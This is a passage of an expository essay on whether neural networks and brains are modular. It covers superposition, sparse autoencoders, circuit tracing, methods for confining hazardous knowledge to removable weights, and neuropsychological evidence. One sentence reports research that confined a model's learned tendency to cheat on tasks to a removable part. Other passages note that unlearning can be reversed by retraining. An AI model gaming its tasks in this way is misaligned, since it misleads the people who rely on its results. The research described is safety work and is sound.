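An intervention gives stronger evidence that the conversational style matters. Kim, Lai and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They tested the model on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a variety of perspectives.

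These voices have almost none of the insulation Minsky described, because they use the same weights and each can draw on everything the others have written. Nobody had to design them, either. When Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on the puzzles and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, self-questioning and internal disagreement became more frequent in its output. A copy first trained on written dialogues learned faster, reaching about 38% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28% for a copy first trained on monologues. The model without either kind of prior training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

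## Can a densely connected network be understood and changed part by part?

When a model writes out opposing arguments, anyone can follow them, but the activity that produces each word is much harder to follow. It consists of opaque sums, which led Minsky to call such networks black boxes. He also saw "no natural way" to divide a distributed network into parts that match the parts of the problem it is solving. Researchers have since tried to separate the sums inside trained networks. They have also changed training so that chosen knowledge is stored in chosen weights.

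### Three features in two units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a colour or the subject of a sentence. Many units respond to several unrelated features, which makes networks harder to read than if every feature had its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, attributes this to superposition, in which each feature is a direction in a layer's activity and the directions overlap, so the layer can store more features than it has units.

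Their toy network squeezes a list of feature strengths f into a smaller number of units h and then tries to read the list back:

h = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are two units and three features, with b = 0 and the directions spaced evenly around a circle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two directions have a dot product of −0.5, which is the interference between them.

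| Features present | Activity of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, but when two are present each comes out at half strength, and when all three are present they cancel completely. Sharing the units this way works better than giving A and B a unit each and always reporting C as absent, provided the features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.017 with sharing and 0.1 without. If each is present half the time, sharing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes intermediate cases, in which a network drops some features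 and gives the rest overlapping directions.

Minsky's objection applies here, because A and B at strength 1 produce the same sum as A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1. But if we know that at most two of the three features are present, only the first combination is possible, and we can recover both strengths exactly. In general, features are much easier to recover from their sum when we know that few of them are present at a time.

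Elhage and colleagues thought superposition probably occurs in real networks, but were much less sure that the toy model's neat geometry does.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder uses the same assumption to take a real network's activity apart. It is a second network that learns a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ and rebuilds each pattern of activity from a few of them:

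h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training makes the two sides as close as possible while keeping most of the strengths z at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it.

In 2024, dictionaries for a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers call the unexplained variance dark matter. According to the review, they measure it in several ways, so the published percentages are not directly comparable.

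A high percentage of variance explained can also be misleading. In many language models, a few units are extremely active on certain tokens, and most of the variance lies in a single direction. If that direction accounts for 99% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the rest will still explain almost 99.7% of the total. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

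Delisle and Tan also trained each dictionary more than once and checked whether the same features came back. In five of their ten models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dominant direction caused this, because many different sets of features can add up to it. When they removed it before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models. But across whole dictionaries, the recurrence rate stayed between 44% and 68%.

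Two equally good dictionaries can give different lists of features, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat features as the network's parts. Dictionaries also do poorly in tests where the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activity built from 3,200 features. One kind of dictionary explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the features. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, the best of four methods recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

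Even a feature with a clear meaning can fail to activate on some inputs that fit that meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss those cases.

### Tracing circuits

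Explaining a network also requires knowing how it computes one feature from another. In small networks, researchers have worked out some of these steps completely. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C. In an attention-only model with two layers, two attention heads do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains a record that B came before it. When the model reaches the second B, the later head attends to the position with that record and makes C more likely as the next token. Larger models use a more complicated version of this mechanism.

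Circuit tracing extends this kind of analysis to larger models with the help of dictionaries. Researchers replace each feed-forward layer with sparse features that read the activity at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature on a particular prompt. In the simplest case,

contribution = strength of the source × (direction it writes · direction the target reads)

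A source with a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the target. The result is a diagram of the route from the prompt to the answer.

Barez and colleagues report that when features completely replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by adding back the errors and fixing the attention shares at their original values, but the diagram then does not show why attention went where it did. That would be a serious omission for the model that learned to count by pointing, because much of what it had learned was to move its attention from one object to the next.

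Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour under study. Models often have several routes to the same answer, and the components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, which may matter most for a safety check.

The sums are therefore less opaque than Minsky thought, though nobody has fully separated them in a large model. His question was also harder than the one researchers have answered, because he wanted other parts of the same mind to understand the network and reuse its components. Researchers can record all of a network's activity and use a great deal of computation to analyse it. Training the features for Gemma-2-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, took some 3,800 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips. A sparse autoencoder does build a rough model of another network from that network's activity, as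 Minsky supposed some of our agencies do, but the network being modelled does not use the result.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Changing a network is a separate problem from understanding it. A developer may want a model that knows medicine but not how to make a biological weapon. Unlearning methods adjust a finished model's weights until it fails at the unwanted subject. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), someone who wants the knowledge back can undo current methods with a few steps of training. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) traces the difficulty to entanglement, in which training examples share weights, as the rose and the steak did.

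Developers could instead filter out the unwanted text before training. This works well if they can find all of it, but labelling so much text accurately is expensive, and every combination of permitted subjects requires its own training run.

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed keeping the text and controlling where the network learns it. All the weights can help produce an answer, but during backpropagation the program blocks some of the corrections, depending on the subject of the example. In one experiment, the word "California" could train only one of the many numbers in the model's internal representation. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the program did not restrict those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a part of the network becomes useful for a subject, it reduces the error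 on related examples, so training on those examples changes the other parts less.

Their test on a larger model gave less clear results. They confined 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting those units raised the loss on virology by 1.69, but raised the loss on general text even more, by 1.94. After brief retraining on general text and then on two virology examples, the losses were 0.18 and 0.03 above their original levels. The virology knowledge was partly separate, but the model needed retraining after the deletion.

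Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by applying the mask directly to the weights. For a weight wᵢ and a training example x,

change in wᵢ = −η mᵢ(x) gᵢ(x)

where η is the step size, gᵢ is the gradient, and mᵢ(x) is 1 if examples like x may change this weight and 0 if they may not. This selective gradient masking provides separate learning without separate wiring.

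Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the weights in those parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched these weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the rest could change any weight, which allowed for mistakes in the labels. After training, they set the biology weights to zero.

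They compared the result with two filters. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. A negative figure means it would have needed more.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
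| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because they replaced the missing articles with more general ones. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. It reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects far less than the strict filter did, but more than the weak one. Medical articles contain some biology, so the model presumably stored part of what it learned from them in the biology weights.

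The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its lost biology knowledge, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

### Leaks and missing labels

Masking has its clearest advantage over filtering when some of the unwanted text has no label. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it would be, so less than 1% had leaked into the remaining weights. A filter would have let through all 144 million tokens. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though these are tiny by current standards.

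Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design called GRAM in models with up to 5 billion weights. They added four small modules to each feed-forward layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from one of these fields always trained that field's module, but in the main experiment it also trained the shared weights half the time. They allowed this overlap because stricter separation would have made the model worse at the field, even with the module attached.

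A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run replaces the five that filtering needed for the five versions in the study. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The modules also worked well together, although the researchers had never trained the model with all of them active. When half the text had no labels, GRAM without the relevant modules predicted text in the removed fields as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered models reached 85%. (Even a thorough removal leaves a fairly high figure, since much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English.)

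These methods require training from scratch, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. They copy the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, then train only the copies and the router on hazardous text. They train the original experts on general text, and these gradually lose the hazardous knowledge. Removing the copies from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points.

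Some of the knowledge stayed in the original weights, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light round of ordinary unlearning. Further training on 250 million tokens then raised their model's score on the biology test from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the model unlearned with the best rival method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they kept the removable experts attached during this further training and took them out again afterwards, so the experts could absorb what the model relearned. The comparison therefore does not test how quickly the knowledge would return if somebody downloaded the public version, which lacks those experts, and trained it.

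### Safety and inspection

Dividing a network gives developers a specific part to remove, and the removal lasts longer than ordinary unlearning. Developers can remove behaviors as well as factual knowledge this way. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, confined a tendency to cheat on tasks to a removable part of a model. Such results support Minsky's view that insulation makes a system easier to change. They also show that a designer can impose boundaries on a dense network through the training signal, so the network doesn't have to form them by itself.

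GRAM controls which text changes a module but not how the module represents what it learns. We know that the virology module contains knowledge of virology, but we would still need a dictionary or a circuit diagram to find out how it works. More modestly, Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for strong activity in a module as a sign that the model is using the restricted knowledge.

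The designer also has to know before training which subjects to separate, and some subjects do not separate cleanly. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can remove a capability that overlaps heavily with a desirable one. They do not know whether their divisions would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

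Removal also affects only what a model has stored, so a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to be as vulnerable to this as filtered ones.

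## Does evidence from people and brains call for separate modules?

Developers who switch off a model's virology module already know what it was for, whereas neuropsychologists try to infer which parts a healthy mind has from the abilities a patient has lost after a stroke, an infection or an injury.

### The inference from two patients

In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that new information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This case alone does not prove that two memory systems exist, because long-term storage may demand more of a single system.

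After a severe head injury, the patient KF could repeat only the first of two digits, yet he scored normally on a test of long-term learning. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* that when the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF from Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that such a case was theoretically impossible.

HM and KF form a double dissociation, since each kept the ability the other had lost. KF could still learn new things, so there must be a route into long-term memory that bypasses the part of short-term memory he had lost. Psychologists applied the same reasoning to reading, grammar, number and vision, and often concluded that two tasks depend on separate modules.

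Comparing two patients can also mislead. Suppose that one system performs two tasks, and that damage hardly affects task 1 until it becomes severe, while task 2 declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, and a severely injured one 10% and 30%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but different amounts of damage to one system explain both results. Shallice pointed out that this explanation fails if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks.

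### Opposite deficits from one network

Two patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may read "forest" as "tree", passed Shallice's test. CAV read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) obtained a similar pattern by damaging a network with no separable components.

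The network, which Plaut had built with Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 words through their meanings. Signals went from units for letters through a hidden layer to 98 units for features of meaning, and from there to units for speech sounds. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pushed a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Cutting connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while concrete words suffered more when connections to the clean-up units were cut. Concrete words had more features of meaning for the clean-up units to use, so abstract words depended more on the direct route from letters to meaning.

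A psychologist would therefore have been right to infer that the network had two parts with different roles, but wrong to infer one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, because both kinds of word used both sets of connections. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria considers the disagreement with Plaut to be mainly about whether such parts should be called "modules". The parts are specialized to some degree, but their access to information is not closed and they do not learn separately.

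Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, used a simpler design that connected spelling directly to meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random to create 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients showed the opposite. This reproduces Plaut's double dissociation with damage to only one set of connections, although Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small. Damage to connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more, which suggests that even this network developed some division of labour.

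Random variation is also a problem for studies of real patients. According to *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve of one network's performance. Neuropsychologists are most likely to write about patients with striking deficits, which may come from those tails. Plaut raised similar concerns about studies of single patients.

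Small networks exaggerate the variation. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. In the smaller one, a single connection's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all the contributions, because the others cancelled most of it. Removing that connection could therefore change the answer completely. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, leaving only the pattern in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. This may matter for Plaut's result, since each hidden layer in that network had only ten units.

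### Damage with distant effects

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, questioned the assumption that brain damage has only local effects and leaves the rest of the mind working as before. The assumption is reasonable if the parts of the mind are encapsulated, but if they constantly influence each other, losing one may change how the others behave. Farah gave three examples, from face recognition, visual attention and knowledge of living things.

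The third example builds on a network from *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991). A patient called JBR could identify 90% of pictures of nonliving things but only 6% of pictures of living things. He described a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but did not know what a parrot was. Another patient, VER, showed a weaker version of the opposite pattern, matching 86% of animal names to the right picture but only 63% of object names. These cases seem to show that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately.

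Warrington and her colleagues had suggested that the brain instead separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they do. To test this, Farah and McClelland asked students to underline descriptions of appearance or function in dictionary definitions. Descriptions of appearance outnumbered those of function by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but only by 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. The researchers then built a network that represented meaning with 60 visual and 20 functional units, and trained it to link the names and pictures of ten living and ten nonliving things. The table shows how often the network still made the right link after damage.

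| Units destroyed | Living things | Nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 80% of functional units | 100% | 87% |

The network divided knowledge by type of information, yet when damaged it showed deficits by category. Patients like JBR often lose knowledge of what animals do as well as how they look, which still seemed to favour a store for living things. The network reproduced this pattern too. Its units supported each other's activity, and a living thing had on average 16 visual units and only two functional ones. Destroying visual units therefore left the undamaged functional units with too little support to become properly active.

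This network shows that abilities can fail in patterns that don't match the divisions between a system's parts. It did have distinct parts, so it isn't evidence that the mind is uniform. The title of Plaut's commentary on Farah, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994), makes a narrower claim.

### What survives of the inference

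Davies argues that a double dissociation never proved that modules exist, and that few neuropsychologists thought it did. They were looking for the best explanation of their evidence, as other scientists do, and networks such as Plaut's added new candidate explanations. Chater likewise thinks that researchers have to judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence. The inference can also fail when a system does have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes damaging a simple electrical system in various ways, and concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal the modules of a modular system.

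A double dissociation in which each patient outperforms the other on one task can still rule out particular theories, as the case of KF did for the theory that all memories pass through short-term storage. Such a dissociation also makes it unlikely that the two tasks depend in the same way on a single resource, and scans that show damage in different places strengthen the case. These findings support specialized function, the second of the four senses of "module", but provide little evidence about closed access.

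HM's case also provides evidence of separate learning systems. He improved from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, but could not remember practising. Surgeons had removed much of his hippocampus, which the theory of complementary learning systems identifies as the brain's fast learning system.

### One mechanism or two for the past tense

The longest-running argument over whether the mind uses one mechanism or two concerns the past tense of English verbs. Young children often say "went" correctly, later start to say "goed", and eventually return to "went". In the middle stage they can also add "-ed" to a verb an experimenter has invented, turning "rick" into "ricked". Many psychologists concluded that the children had acquired a rule.

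Rumelhart and McClelland reproduced these stages with a single pattern associator in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). It had 460 units for the sound of the verb, each connected to all 460 units for the sound of its past tense, so regular and irregular verbs used the same 211,600 weights. They first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. Then they added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. For about twenty rounds, forms like "goed" were stronger than the correct irregular forms, because the weight changes for the new verbs interfered with the old ones. After 190 rounds with all 420 verbs, the network made almost no errors.

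In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince made eight objections to the network. It could not represent some words, and it could learn rules that no human language has. It sometimes produced forms that no adult would say, such as "membled" for "mailed". Because it received only the sound of a verb, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, whereas English has "rang" and "wrung".

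They also rejected its explanation of the children's errors. The share of irregular verbs in its training fell suddenly from 80% to 20% when the new verbs were added, and this caused the errors. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but pointed out that children's vocabularies grow very rapidly at some stage.

Pinker and Prince showed that a system of rules can go through the same stages. Suppose a learner uses the rule with the highest score, which is the rule's strength multiplied by how well it matches the verb. A tentative rule that turns "speak" into "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, so it scores 0.75. The rule that adds "-ed" has a match of only 0.2. At a strength of 2 it scores 0.4 and loses, but once more regular verbs have raised its strength to 4, it scores 0.8 and the learner says "speaked". We therefore cannot tell from the stages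 whether children use rules or a network.

Pinker went on to develop a theory that people store irregular forms in a memory that works much like a connectionist network, and that a separate rule adds "-ed" whenever this memory supplies no form. Evidence from patients seemed to confirm this. *A Neural Dissociation within Language* (Ullman et al., 1997) reported that people with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs and people with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular ones.

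But a single network can also produce this double dissociation. McClelland and Lupyan trained a network that normally inflected every verb correctly in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of the regular verbs and 22% of the exceptions. When they instead hid the regular ending 60% of the time, as if it were hard to hear, the network learned 38% of the regular verbs and 97% of the exceptions. They did not present this as a realistic model of any child, since a real hearing problem would also affect the exceptions.

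Differences between the verbs may explain some of the evidence from patients. Irregular verbs tend to be common, and Bullinaria showed that general damage to one distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Regular past tenses also often end in consonant clusters that are hard to pronounce. In *Deficits in phonology and past-tense morphology*, Bird, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003) studied patients with aphasia who did worse on regular verbs. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers compared verbs that were equally hard to pronounce.

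McClelland and Patterson add that a true rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, whereas children acquire the regular past tense gradually and both sound and meaning affect its use. The point about gradual learning is weak because the rules in Pinker and Prince's example also gained strength gradually. The effect of meaning is harder to explain with a rule that applies to every verb in the same way.

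### What later networks learned about verbs

Pinker and Prince later stressed that they had never claimed networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. They wanted to know how people learn it, so a more accurate network does not settle that question.

Later networks were more accurate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained a network that correctly inflected nearly all the verbs in its training set, regular and irregular, and nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. In *Are We There Yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) compared this network with people on invented verbs. How closely it matched people varied between training runs, and even the average of many runs matched them less well than an older rule-based program did.

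Today's language models produce regular and irregular past tenses almost without error, though nobody gave them a separate mechanism for rules. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-J, an older model, turns invented adjectives into nouns. Where English is regular, as with adjectives ending in "-ish", which take "-ness", a rule-based model and one based on similar known words predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. The model based on similar words did much better where English varies between "-ness" and "-ity". The frequency of individual words also affected GPT-J's choices, even for regular forms.

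Li and Li's small model also used many of the same neurons for regular and irregular nouns, although it was tested on agreement, not the past tense. Still, the evidence from language models favours one mechanism for both kinds of word, at least in networks. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had won the debate about people, and that still seems right. Even if the two-route theory proved correct, that would mainly establish specialized function.

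### A brain network for language

Brain scans give stronger evidence for a division between language and other kinds of thought. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, had volunteers read sentences and lists of invented words in a scanner. In each person, they marked the areas that responded more to the sentences. Marking them individually matters because their position varies, and averaging many brains can make neighbouring areas seem to overlap. The same people then did arithmetic, held information in memory, suppressed habitual responses, and listened to music. The language areas responded little or not at all to these tasks.

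In *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) found something similar for logic. Inferences that depended on words like "if" and "or" mainly engaged areas outside the language network, while inferences that depended on grammar engaged the language areas.

Studies of patients with damaged language areas can show whether arithmetic survives without those areas, which a brain scan cannot. Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere and severe problems with grammar. All three could still calculate, and could even solve problems with brackets, which are structured rather like a sentence inside a sentence.

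The language network therefore has a specialized function, and arithmetic does not need all of it. This resembles the separation between language and formal reasoning that Han and colleagues found in language models. But the network's lack of response to arithmetic does not mean that it is encapsulated, because the experiments tested which tasks engage it, not what information can reach it while it works.

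Within the language network, the evidence favours the connectionists. Fedorenko and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network*, found no area that responded to sentence structure but not to the meanings of words. This is some evidence against an autonomous grammar module, although a scan averages over many thousands of neurons and could miss a finer division.

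The language network does not need a fixed location either. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who grew up without a left temporal lobe. Her language was normal, and her right hemisphere handled it. Rumelhart and McClelland had expected that one region could take over another's work like this. Plaut and Behrmann (2011) give a similar account of the brain areas for faces and words. They describe the specialization of these areas as graded, and use an artificial neural network to show how it can arise from general learning principles.

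### Signals across the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, instead recorded from nearly the whole brain during one task. Each mouse saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to move it to the centre. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on this task and recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 areas.

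Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain where activity also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

A companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), looked at expectations. For a stretch of trials the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, and then the favoured side switched. The mice learned which side to expect, and this expectation showed up in at least 20% to 30% of the areas, including the first stage of the visual cortex and the structure that relays signals to it from the eye.

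These results count against closed access, because something the mouse has learned about the task reaches the earliest stages of vision. A defender of Fodor could answer that the expectation only shifts the animal's attention, which is how Firestone and Scholl explain many effects in people. The recordings also do not show that every area uses the signals it carries, and Saha and colleagues' networks carried some signals they did not use.

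The study is weak evidence against specialized function because it used only one task. An area that is active while a mouse turns a wheel may be inactive while it looks for food or recognizes another mouse. The main difficulty for Minsky's view is how widely the signals travel. He expected agencies to have little information about each other's work, though "about to move" or "reward received" could be the kind of summary he had in mind.

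### How the cortex spends its wiring

Minsky conjectured that large minds need dense connections only over short distances. *Weight consistency specifies regularities of macaque cortical networks* (Markov and colleagues, 2011) reports how many connections in monkey brains are local. The researchers injected a dye into eight areas of the cortex. Nerve fibres carried the dye back to their cell bodies, so the researchers could count the neurons that send signals to each injection site. About 80% were in the same area and 15% in neighbouring areas. Only 3% were in more distant parts of the cortex, and most of the remainder were beneath the cortex.

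Minsky was right that the cortex is sparsely connected, if we count individual connections. It is less sparse if we count the pairs of areas that are connected at all. In a larger study in 2014, Markov and colleagues found that about 66% of the possible connections among 29 areas exist, though many are very weak. Each area therefore receives signals from about 18 of the other 28, whereas each processor in a 32-processor n-cube computer has only five links. Minsky's other sketch, in which agencies are densely connected inside and each pair is joined by a single link, matches the cortex better.

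The cortex also uses more wiring than it needs. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal component placement, but short processing paths*, calculated that rearranging the areas of a macaque's cortex could shorten its total wiring by 32%. The extra length comes from long-distance connections. When they replaced these with the shortest possible ones, signals had to pass through more intermediate areas to cross the network.

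The brain's connections are mostly local, which is evidence for some degree of separate wiring. It is weaker evidence that the brain needs insulation, because a limit on fibre length could produce the same pattern, as simulations by Bowers and Bullinaria suggest.
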